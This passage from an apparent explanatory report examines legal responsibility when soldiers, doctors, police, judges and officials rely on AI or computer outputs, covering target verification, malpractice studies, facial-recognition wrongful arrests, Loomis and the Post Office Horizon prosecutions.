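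Heller concludes that the gap is a reason to prohibit autonomous weapons only if they make it larger. Human mistakes are common, and he cites an estimate that misidentification caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. He also thinks critics exaggerate how hard it is to convict people who use these weapons. An operator who kept using a weapon after learning that it behaved unpredictably could hardly plead ignorance. When many people are involved, one of them may have known enough to be guilty even if the others did not.

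Heller gives the example of a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The officer who activates it doesn't know that it can't tell them apart, but its programmer does, and Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. This is less convincing than his other examples. Aiding and abetting normally means helping someone else to commit a crime, and on his account the officer has not committed one. A prosecutor would probably need another theory, for example that the programmer used the officer as an innocent instrument.

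Bo agrees that the gap is older than AI but thinks lawyers should not accept it as inevitable. She attributes it partly to laws aimed mainly at intended harm, a lack of political will, and a belief that some mistakes are bound to happen. She draws on Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's study of air strikes, in which everyone involved can shift the blame. The analyst who estimates the casualties feels pressed by the commander, the commander relies on the estimate, and both can point to poor intelligence. Calling the result a "mistake" can hide a failure in how the military selects its targets.

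She also objects that armies mostly use AI to help people choose targets, not to replace them. Programmers and data labellers influence what a decision-support system recommends, and the recommendation influences what the operator believes. If the operator then approves a wrong target, it makes little sense to ask whether the error was human or mechanical. Bo also doubts that anyone has the figures for a fair comparison, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and a system may be less accurate on a new battlefield than it was in tests.

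Heller's (2025) reply, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, agrees that researchers should study how people and machines work together. Heller calls automation bias a reasonable fear, but says it is a problem only when the machine's recommendations are wrong. When they are right, the danger is that people will reject them. He therefore wants humans in the loop if we can't trust the weapons and out of it if we can.

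This is too simple, because few systems are equally trustworthy in every situation. A system might recognise tanks very well and ambulances badly. A reviewer could then prevent some terrible errors with ambulances while adding a few with tanks, so the useful question is which cases to send to a person. Heller is right that this needs evidence, and his argument depends on comparing people and machines in particular combat situations.

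Heller and Bo are partly answering different questions. When deciding whether to ban a weapon, it is fair to ask whether soldiers would do any better without it. But this comparison doesn't show that the law should keep ignoring careless mistakes, whether soldiers make them with or without the weapon, and it doesn't help the family of someone killed in an ambulance by such a mistake.

Bo also worries about the speed and scale at which AI can propose targets. Suppose that analysts propose 50 targets a month and 10% are wrong, while an AI system proposes 500 and 5% are wrong. The system's error rate is half the analysts', but the number of wrong targets reaching reviewers each month rises from 5 to 25.

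### Proposals for new offences

The legal scholar Jens Ohlin has made the mildest proposal, a new crime of "recklessly perpetrating an international crime". Courts could then convict operators who noticed a serious risk to civilians and fired anyway. The new crime would do little about pure automation bias, because an operator who sincerely trusts the system has not noticed the risk.

Coco therefore suggests that lawmakers consider requiring only negligence, or even no mental element. Sentences could be lower than for intentional crimes, to reflect the lesser blame. The main argument for a lower mental requirement is that operators would take more care if they knew they would be held accountable for their mistakes, though experiments on accountability have had mixed results.

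The main objection to strict liability, and a very strong one, is that criminal law should punish people only for what they are personally to blame for. Coco mentions this principle of individual culpability but leaves the debate for others. If the Tornado had been an airliner, strict liability would have made the Patriot crew criminals even if no reasonable crew could have done better. Crews could be sure of avoiding conviction only by not firing, even though the next symbol on the screen might be a real missile.

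A negligence offence is easier to justify because it is limited to people who could and should have taken more care. Even so, "war criminal" is a harsh label for someone who was careless, even if the sentence is shorter. A separate offence of negligent killing in military law would more accurately describe what the operator did, and could still require a serious departure from reasonable care.

Any new offence could also punish the wrong people. Bo cites research on aviation accidents which found that pilots continued to take the blame as automated systems took over more of the flying. Soldiers who approve a system's targets are similarly easy to identify and prosecute. Their commanders may have decided how much time they had to review each target, and an offence that covered only the soldiers would let those commanders off.

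Coco also mentions a less drastic measure, requiring operators to explain in full why they approved a target or chose not to veto it. A written explanation would give a court some evidence of what the operator believed, although a crew with only one minute could not write anything useful. Beck and colleagues found that people correct fewer errors when disagreeing with a system takes more work, so approving a target should take at least as much explanation as rejecting it.

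### The duty to verify a recommended target

A court needs a standard of care to decide whether an operator was negligent, and the law of war already has one. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective.

This duty can apply to an ordinary reviewer as well as to a general. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes the British military manual on this point. The manual extends the duty to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, and its test is whether the person has any discretion in how to carry out the attack. A reviewer who can reject a recommended target seems to have that discretion.

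Sari divides verification into four steps. The attacker must gather information about the target, assess how reliable that information is, decide whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object they are about to hit is the one they assessed. The duty applies to the particular object and not just its type. Rocket launchers are lawful targets, but the attacker must still verify that the shape on a sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry.

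A recommendation may help with all four steps, but accepting it does not complete them. The Danish and Norwegian manuals say that it is not enough for a target to be on an approved list. The intelligence must also be current, and the attacker must keep reassessing the target until the attack. An operator who says "the system had already approved it" has therefore not shown that they met their own obligations.

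An operator who does everything feasible to verify a target has complied with the duty, even if the strike hits an airliner. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, interprets this as weighing the civilian harm that a precaution would prevent against its military disadvantages, such as delay or danger to the attacker's own troops.

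An extra check that halved the number of wrong targets would prevent 100 errors per 1,000 recommendations in a system that gets 200 of them wrong, but only 5 in a system that gets 10 wrong. The delay for this check might therefore be legally required with the first system but not with the second, although preventing five mistaken attacks could still easily justify a short delay. Making this comparison requires knowing the system's error rate, so Wolf lists measuring it as the first precaution in choosing the features by which a system picks out targets.

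Countries disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway requires that a target be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief that is not mere speculation. If the best available evidence gave a 60% chance that a target was lawful, an attack would pass the Norwegian test but probably not the French one. Sari thinks looking for a single threshold is a mistake, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the danger of misidentifying the target. This seems right, since an attacker should need better evidence before firing at a possible airliner than at a possible empty truck.

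Wolf describes two ways a reviewer might catch a wrong recommendation. One is to look at some of the system's data and ask whether the answer seems right. Retracing the whole analysis would rarely be realistic, because the system may combine many weak clues, such as how often a person changes phones. The other is to check evidence the system has not used. This seems more promising, because a reviewer who looks only at the same data may repeat the system's error, but the new evidence must distinguish civilians from fighters. Reviewers of Israel's Lavender system reportedly checked only that a proposed target was male, which would not identify any civilian man on the list.

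Failing to verify a target is not a separate crime under the Rome Statute, but it can put the attacker's country in breach of the law of war. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines villagers who flee an attack at night and approach a military base, carrying machetes to protect themselves. A system flags them as a threat, sentries confirm it, and the commander gives permission to fire. She argues that an honest and reasonable mistake of this kind does not violate the ban on attacking civilians if the commander did everything feasible to verify the target, whether the false information came from a computer or a sentry. Other scholars believe that any attack directed at civilians violates the ban, and Pacholska admits that support for her view is modest.

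Pacholska argues that a mistake of fact must be reasonable to excuse a state, whereas a defendant at the International Criminal Court needs only an honest one. An operator who sincerely but carelessly trusts a system could therefore be innocent of a war crime even though the operator's country has broken the law. Pacholska cites the 2015 US air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, as an unintended attack that violated both the ban on attacking civilian targets and the duty to take precautions. Countries often compensate victims without admitting legal responsibility, even for obvious violations, so a family may receive money and never learn whether the attack was unlawful.

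## Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

A doctor who carelessly trusts a diagnostic system can lose a negligence suit, whereas carelessness is rarely enough for a war-crimes conviction. The patient must prove that a competent doctor would not have acted on the system's advice and that the patient was injured as a result, but need not prove that the doctor knew the advice was wrong. The defence "I followed the system" therefore mainly concerns whether the doctor was careful enough.

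### The steps of a negligence claim

Suppose a hospital routinely uses an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. A doctor accepts a wrong recommendation for a woman with ovarian cancer, and she gets worse. To win compensation, she has to establish each of the following:

- *Duty.* Doctors owe their patients reasonable care. An AI system can't owe anyone a legal duty because, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, point out, it is not a legal person and can't be a defendant. The doctor's own duty remains.
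- *Standard of care.* This is the level of care that the duty demands. American courts traditionally based it on custom, meaning the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have. According to Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, some now ask what a reasonable doctor would do. The spread of AI could change the answer under either test.
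- *Breach.* The doctor must have fallen below that standard. The plea matters most at this step, as evidence that a competent doctor could have made the same choice.
- *Causation.* The breach must have led to the injury. If the doctor never opened the patient's file, but nothing in it would have exposed the wrong dose, the claim may fail even though the doctor was careless.
- *Harm.* If a pharmacist catches the wrong dose in time, the doctor was just as careless, but the patient has no injury to claim for.

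*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same framework in the United States and Germany. The main difference is that American juries choose between experts hired by the two sides, while German courts appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the case.

### Which choices create liability

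The chemotherapy example comes from Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, an early and influential legal analysis. They started from the rule that the law protects doctors who provide standard care. The AI can recommend the standard dose or a different one, it can be right or wrong, and the doctor can follow or reject its advice, which makes eight combinations. In four of them the doctor ends up giving the right dose, so there is normally no injury to sue over. The rule gives these results for the other four:

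| AI's recommendation | Doctor's choice | Liable if standard care means the usual dose? | Liable if following the AI becomes standard care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, correct | Rejects it | Yes | Yes |
| Standard dose, wrong for this patient | Follows it | No | No |
| Nonstandard dose, correct | Rejects it | No | Possibly |
| Nonstandard dose, wrong | Follows it | Yes | Possibly not |

In the third column, the AI's advice does not affect liability. Doctors are liable only when they injure a patient by departing from standard care, so a doctor who injured a patient with a nonstandard dose cannot use the AI's recommendation as a defence.

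According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues concluded that the safest way to use medical AI was as "a confirmatory tool". This makes legal sense but wastes much of the technology's value, since a system that is better than the doctor can help only when the two disagree. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, a review of cancer care, finds that doctors prefer to use AI this way while the law remains undeveloped.

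The last column shows what could change as AI becomes part of ordinary practice. In a passage that HealthExec quotes, Price and colleagues predicted that courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence for nonstandard care "well before" they held doctors liable for rejecting its advice. If so, for a period doctors could either follow or reject a nonstandard recommendation without being held liable.

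Courts could come to expect doctors to consult an AI system, as most American states already require them to consult a prescription database, but still let them decide whether to follow its recommendation. A doctor who read the recommendation and had a good medical reason to reject it would then have met the standard of care, even if the AI turned out to be right.

### The Sampson case

No court appears to have ruled on whether a doctor was negligent for following or rejecting an AI's advice. Guha and Mello reviewed 803 American court cases and found 51 relevant decisions on physical injuries from AI and other software, many of them outside medicine. *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) said that courts had yet to address claims in which both the user and the manufacturer of medical AI might be responsible. *Doctors who disagree with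 AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) still found few established precedents. Most malpractice claims settle privately, so some disputes may have left no public record.

The Supreme Court of Alabama came close to the question in 2023. Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a heart-screening clinic in 2015, months after his father died of a congenital heart defect. According to the court's opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, published by Justia, the clinic tested him and sent the measurements to HeartWise, the company behind the screening programme. HeartWise's software compared them with set protocols and produced a report that classed the ultrasound of his left ventricle as "normal". His mother remembered a nurse practitioner telling him that he had a clean bill of health. He died less than three weeks later of a congenital heart condition.

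One of the clinic's doctors testified that he had read Sampson's heart trace himself, but that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. If a careful doctor would have examined the images, the software's "normal" result would be a weak defence, because the clinic already had them. Sampson's widow would still have to prove that examining them would have revealed the condition in time to save him.

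The Supreme Court did not decide these questions. The trial judge had ruled for all the defendants without a trial, but according to FindLaw's *Alicia Marie Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, the doctors acknowledged that they had never asked for such a ruling on negligence. The Supreme Court therefore revived the negligence claims against them and sent the case back. No later published decision seems to address their reliance on the report.

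The court rejected the negligence claim against the software company, HeartWise, but revived a fraud claim because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on what HeartWise said about its programme. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors, but omits the fraud claim. HeartWise had argued that only the clinic and its doctors owed Sampson a duty. When a developer wins on this argument, the doctors are left to answer for trusting its report.

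### How mock jurors judge a choice of treatment

Because there are so few rulings to study, researchers have asked people to judge invented cases. Tobia and colleagues used the chemotherapy example in March 2020 with a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four versions, in which an AI recommended either the standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg), and the doctor followed or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

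Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, who stood in for court-appointed experts. Higher averages are better for the doctor:

| Dose the patient received | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
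| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the effect of following the AI's advice from the effect of giving standard care. In the 2020 study, following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the patient received, while giving the standard dose instead of the nonstandard one raised it by 0.68. Under the traditional rule, the advice should have made no difference.

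In both American samples, doctors who followed wrong advice got higher ratings than doctors who rejected correct advice. The effect was much smaller in 2023, when following the AI added 0.42 points to a doctor's rating. This may be because the American public had become less impressed by AI, or because Tacconelli and colleagues worded the question slightly differently, so the two studies don't establish a trend.

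When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, Tacconelli and colleagues found no significant difference between following and rejecting it in any of the three groups. Further tests ruled out only differences of medium size or larger. This resembles the in-between period that Price and colleagues predicted, in which either choice is fairly safe. The German doctors were more lenient than the public and rated following the AI about equally well for both doses. However, the sample of 248 came from four university hospitals and may not represent the experts whom courts appoint.

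These results are average ratings rather than verdicts. Almost every average was above the middle of the scale, so a typical participant might have sided with the doctor in most versions. Participants read a short description alone, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Every version included an AI, so neither study tested whether a doctor would be legally safer without one.

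### Radiologists who miss what the AI flagged

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study led by Michael Bernstein in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a sign of lung cancer. Some participants read that no AI was involved, some that an AI had also missed the abnormality, and some that the AI had found it.

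In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 50% did so when the AI had also missed the bleed, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The share was 72.9% when the AI had found the bleed. In the lung-cancer case, Bettelheim reports that 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. The radiologist therefore got little or no protection from an AI that agreed, and had a much weaker defence when the AI had correctly disagreed.

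Jurors have some reason to judge a radiologist more harshly for missing a bleed that an AI flagged. A correct flag shows the radiologist where to look again, so missing the bleed can be more careless than missing it without help. But jurors know the flag was correct, and the radiologist didn't when reading the scan. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, of which 20 show a bleed. It flags 19 of those and 5% of the other 980, which is 49 scans, so 49 of its 68 flags are false alarms. Radiologists who use this system have to reject most of its flags to do their job properly, but the case that reaches court involves a flag they should have accepted.

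Jurors were more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. Where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of jurors sided with the patient, compared with about a third of those who also learned what share of the AI's "normal" results were mistaken. Bettelheim reports that error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. A doctor's lawyer would want the system's error rates in evidence, and a hospital that never measured them would leave its doctors without that evidence.

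The group's next experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, varied when the radiologist read the scan. All 282 participants considered a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly found nothing. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Only 74 of 140 (52.9%) did so when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result.

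The second radiologist had both looked twice and formed an independent opinion, so the experiment can't show which of these impressed the jurors. It also didn't cover cases in which both the radiologist and the AI miss the abnormality, as AJMC (2026) notes. A practice that makes a doctor look more careful may not make the patient safer. The patient suffered the same brain damage either way, and in studies of real reviewers, deciding before seeing the AI's answer had mixed effects on accuracy.

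### The incentive to defer

These results put a doctor who disagrees with an AI in a bind. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on two things, the chance that the patient is harmed and the chance of being held liable if that happens:

legal risk = chance of harm × chance of liability given harm

In the brain-bleed case, the chance of losing a lawsuit was 73% after rejecting correct advice and 50% after making the same mistake as the AI. As a rough illustration, suppose a doctor thinks following the AI's advice carries a 10% chance of serious harm and rejecting it carries an 8% chance. Rejecting it is better for the patient, but the legal risk is 0.08 × 73% = 5.8%, compared with 0.10 × 50% = 5.0% for following it. On these figures, rejecting the advice is legally safer only if it reduces the chance of harm by about a third or more.

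The dilemma is therefore hardest when the doctor's judgment is only slightly better than the AI's. A doctor who is sure that the recommended dose would kill the patient has both legal and medical reasons to refuse it. The illustration also assumes that every injured patient sues and that real juries would vote like the people in the experiment, so the exact threshold means little.

Legal risk pushes radiologists mostly towards more testing. A doctor who accepts a false alarm and orders another scan is unlikely to be sued, while one who dismisses a correct alarm may be. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that a mistaken disagreement with AI "will be used against you". He added that the extra tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort and raise costs for everyone. A doctor who is worried when the AI finds nothing can order a test with little legal risk,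 so the law hardly discourages that kind of disagreement.

Doctors may not believe that deferring to an AI will protect them legally. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues that following the machine appears to be the safer legal option. But all ten doctors interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) raised concerns about colleagues who might rely on an AI without thinking critically, which could be malpractice. One said of prescribing that "it's still 100% on me". Another worried about how a written record of accepting or rejecting the AI's advice might affect liability.

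Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, argues that developers can design both the recommendation and the record on which a later lawsuit will depend. If the software required a written reason whenever a doctor rejected its advice, but let the doctor accept it with a single click, a patient's lawyer would have a detailed document to attack after a mistaken rejection and almost nothing after a mistaken acceptance. However, a doctor who gave a good reason would benefit from having it on file.

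Jurors may also blame the doctor more readily than anyone else. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that people consistently saw doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide the blame for four accidents involving generative AI, and 36% put some of it on the AI itself. When they learned that an AI can't be legally at fault, they often moved that blame to the AI's user or to the victim. None of the accidents involved a doctor's decision, so the study is only weak evidence of what a malpractice jury might do.

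In November 2026, the American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, the association also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product. The second proposal is easier to defend, because doctors required to use a system often had no chance to test it.

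The first proposal could make the bind worse. If "using it as intended" came to mean accepting its recommendations, a doctor who followed wrong advice would be immune, while one who rejected correct advice could still be sued. A law would remove that advantage if it protected both choices, provided that the doctor had examined the patient's case and had a medical reason for the decision. It would also deny protection to a doctor who approved the recommendation without examining the case.

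## Police officers, officials and lawyers who rely on a system's output

Courts have yet to rule on doctors who follow an AI's advice, but they have often heard police officers, officials and lawyers argue that they relied on a system's output. American judges have let prosecutors use evidence that police found only because a database was wrong, but they routinely fine lawyers who cite cases that a chatbot invented.

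### Robert Williams and the Detroit police

In October 2018, a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security footage was dark, his hat obscured his face, and he never looked straight at the camera. A detective sent a still for a facial-recognition search, in which software compares a face with those in a database and lists the most similar. The search returned an expired driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and jailed him for about 30 hours.

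The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union and others filed for Williams, gives his side of the case. The report that came with the match carried a warning in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification. The detective put Williams's current licence photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security consultant for the shop. She had not been there during the theft, had only seen it on film, and already knew that facial recognition had produced the lead. She picked Williams. The detective then asked for an arrest warrant, describing the match as a "hit". He did not mention that the image was blurred or that the consultant was not an eyewitness.

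The investigation had already taken months, whereas the Patriot crew had only a minute. A few questions about where Williams had been would have shown that he was driving home from work outside the city. Even Detroit's police chief at the time called the case "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

Williams settled with the city in 2024 for $300,000, so no court decided whether the detective had an excuse. Fortune (2024) reports that the police also agreed to review their facial-recognition cases from 2017 to 2023 and to notify a prosecutor of any arrest made without independent evidence. Fox 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement* quotes a department statement that officers had only general policies to guide them when they arrested Williams. The department's later policy treats a match as a tip and requires three people to approve it before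 an investigator can use it.

### Why a match is not probable cause

American police need *probable cause* to arrest someone, which means enough facts for a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime. It requires much less certainty than a conviction, and courts have declined to express it as a percentage. A detective might therefore think a strong match is enough for an arrest.

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were investigating a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's when a facial recognition search led them to Robert Dillon, who lived across the state in Fort Myers. One officer called the result a "93% match". Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search* explains Dillon's objection that such a score measures how similar two images are, not the chance that the person committed the crime.

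That chance also depends on how many people the software searched. Suppose it compares the thief's image with 5 million licence photographs, and each innocent person has a one in 500,000 chance of matching. About ten innocent people will match, so even if the thief is in the database and matches too, each match has about a one in 11 chance of being the thief. Looking only at the top result improves the odds if the thief usually ranks first, but the thief may not be in the database.

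A line-up adds less evidence than it seems to when the suspect was found by a face search. The ACLU (2024) argued in a brief supporting Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested when she was eight months pregnant, that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. The software has already chosen someone who looks like the culprit, so a witness may well choose the same person. If a witness would pick the real thief 80% of the time and each of the ten lookalikes 60% of the time, a positive identification raises the chance of guilt only from 9% to about 12% (0.8 ÷ 6.8).

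Evidence unrelated to appearance is far more useful. If phone records would place the thief near the shop 90% of the time and an innocent lookalike only 1% of the time, finding such a record would raise the chance that the suspect is the thief from 9% to 90%. The consultant's choice of Williams was weaker evidence than either, because she had no memory of the thief to compare with his photograph.

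### The arrests of 2024 and 2025

On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky considered how far a face recognition match could protect a detective from a wrongful-arrest suit. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, who argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. This is the test for *qualified immunity*, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they broke a rule that a reasonable official would have known.

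The judge refused to dismiss the case, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing and may still win, since the ruling only allows the lawsuit to continue. But it is a serious setback for the defence of having followed an algorithm, because the detective could not end the case early by pointing to the match.

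Another case shows the harm a wrong match can do. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* describes how US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025, while she was babysitting four children. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that police treated the match as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). The police deny wrongdoing (CaraComp, *Facial Recognition False Arrest*, 2026).

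Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, investigated the arrest of a 38-year-old man in Jacksonville. The arrest cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter. A police report was still in the records, though it should have been removed after a judge's order. Apologising and dropping the charges would not have undone this harm.

The ACLU of Florida counted 15 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States when Dillon sued in 2026. The count doesn't measure how often matches mislead police, because nobody knows how many searches led to arrests or how many innocent people never learned that software had picked them out. But it makes it harder for a detective to say that nobody could have foreseen the error.

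### Good-faith reliance on a wrong record

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. When police violate it, a court can sometimes exclude the evidence they found, even if it proves that the defendant is guilty. This *exclusionary rule* is mainly meant to discourage the police from breaking the law again. Its good-faith exception first covered officers who reasonably relied on a warrant that a judge should not have signed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Herring v. United States*.

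The Supreme Court extended the good-faith exception to a computer error in *Arizona v. Evans* (1995). Phoenix police stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street, and their computer showed a warrant for his arrest. They arrested him and found marijuana, but a court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence, mainly because excluding it would not have significantly reduced mistakes by court employees.

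In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the police themselves made the mistake. Mark Anderson, an investigator in Alabama, asked whether there were any warrants for Bennie Dean Herring. A clerk in a neighbouring county found one in her database, and Anderson arrested Herring, who had methamphetamine in his pocket and an illegal pistol in his vehicle. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the clerk looked for the paper warrant and discovered that a court had recalled it five months earlier. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the evidence by five votes to four, reasoning that isolated negligence, at some distance from the arrest, is not blameworthy enough to justify excluding evidence and perhaps letting a guilty person go free.

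The plea succeeded in *Herring*. Anderson had good reason to trust the record, and his own county's clerk had asked for a faxed copy of the warrant to confirm it. The majority asked what a reasonably well-trained officer would have known, so its ruling does not give police a general right to trust their computers. It also warned that relying on an unreliable system might be reckless if its errors were systemic, but the clerks in this case could remember no similar mistake.

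This reasoning does not extend easily to a facial-recognition match. A warrant record shows that a judge has ordered an arrest, which gives an officer a reason to act even without knowing the evidence, while a match shows only that two faces look alike. Matches are also wrong far more often than warrant records. Detroit's former police chief estimated that facial recognition, used alone to identify someone, would be wrong 96% of the time. Software that returns a lookalike is working as intended, since it is supposed to find similar faces.

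The plea is more plausible if a detective tells the judge everything, including the quality of the image and the lack of other evidence, and the judge issues a warrant anyway, because the detective could then claim to have relied on the judge's decision. That argument fails if the detective left out the weaknesses of the match. The court in *Herring* restated the rule that a defendant can challenge a warrant that police obtained through deliberate falsehoods or reckless disregard for the truth.

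In the murder case against Qeyeon Tolbert, a trial judge in Cleveland excluded both a facial-recognition match and the evidence from the search that followed. According to Futurism's *Panopticon Problems*, police had identified Tolbert with Clearview, a company's face-search system, and obtained a warrant to search his girlfriend's home. Prosecutors appealed. NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, supported the judge's decision, arguing that the warrant application had presented the detective's own inference as a fact. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* reports that neither of the police employees involved in the searches had received any facial-recognition training. The drawback of this remedy in a murder case is that the excluded evidence may be needed to convict the killer.

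Excluding evidence also does not help someone like Williams, who had nothing for the police to find. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg made this point in her dissent in *Herring*. She thought the decision would most harm innocent people arrested because of careless records, who often could not win damages either, because the officer would have qualified immunity and the department would not be liable for its employees' negligence. Osorio has overcome qualified immunity for now, perhaps because a match alone is a much weaker reason for an arrest than a warrant record.

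### State v. Loomis and the sentencing judge

Judges also receive recommendations from software. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. A report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending. The scores put Loomis at high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

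Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its method secret and he could not check how the program had weighed the facts about him. He also argued that the scores described groups of offenders, while he had a right to an individual sentence. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, partly because he could check the information that went into the program and partly because the trial judge said he would have given the same sentence without it.

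The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and from treating a score as decisive on whether an offender can live safely in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must warn them that the program's method is secret, that it relies on group data, and that studies suggest it may rate minority offenders as higher risk.

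Under these limits, a judge cannot justify a sentence by saying that the score required it, but the limits are hard to enforce. A judge who has already seen a high score can nearly always find other reasons for a severe sentence, and may not know how much the score mattered. Vicente and Matute found that warnings are not a dependable remedy. A judge could instead write down a provisional sentence before seeing the score, though experiments on deciding first have had mixed results.

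An appeal like this one also does not decide whether the judge is personally to blame. If Loomis had won, he would have received a new sentencing hearing, and the judge would have faced no penalty.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office prosecutions are the most serious example of officials trusting a faulty computer system. The system, Horizon, was ordinary accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, not AI. From 1999, it recorded transactions in branches run by mostly self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often demanded that the sub-postmaster repay it, and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data, about 700 of them in prosecutions by the Post Office itself.

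Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in Surrey. In 2010, a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and a judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison while she was pregnant. She had told the court that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, was at fault.

English law made it difficult for defendants to argue that a computer was wrong. Until 2000, prosecutors who used computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed this requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless there was evidence that it did not. This presumption saves time when the machine is simple, but a sub-postmaster who saw an unexplained shortfall could not inspect Horizon's code or error logs. The Post Office and Fujitsu had far better access to the evidence that could overturn the presumption.

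In 2019, after hundreds of sub-postmasters sued, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that its early version was not remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing. In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions.

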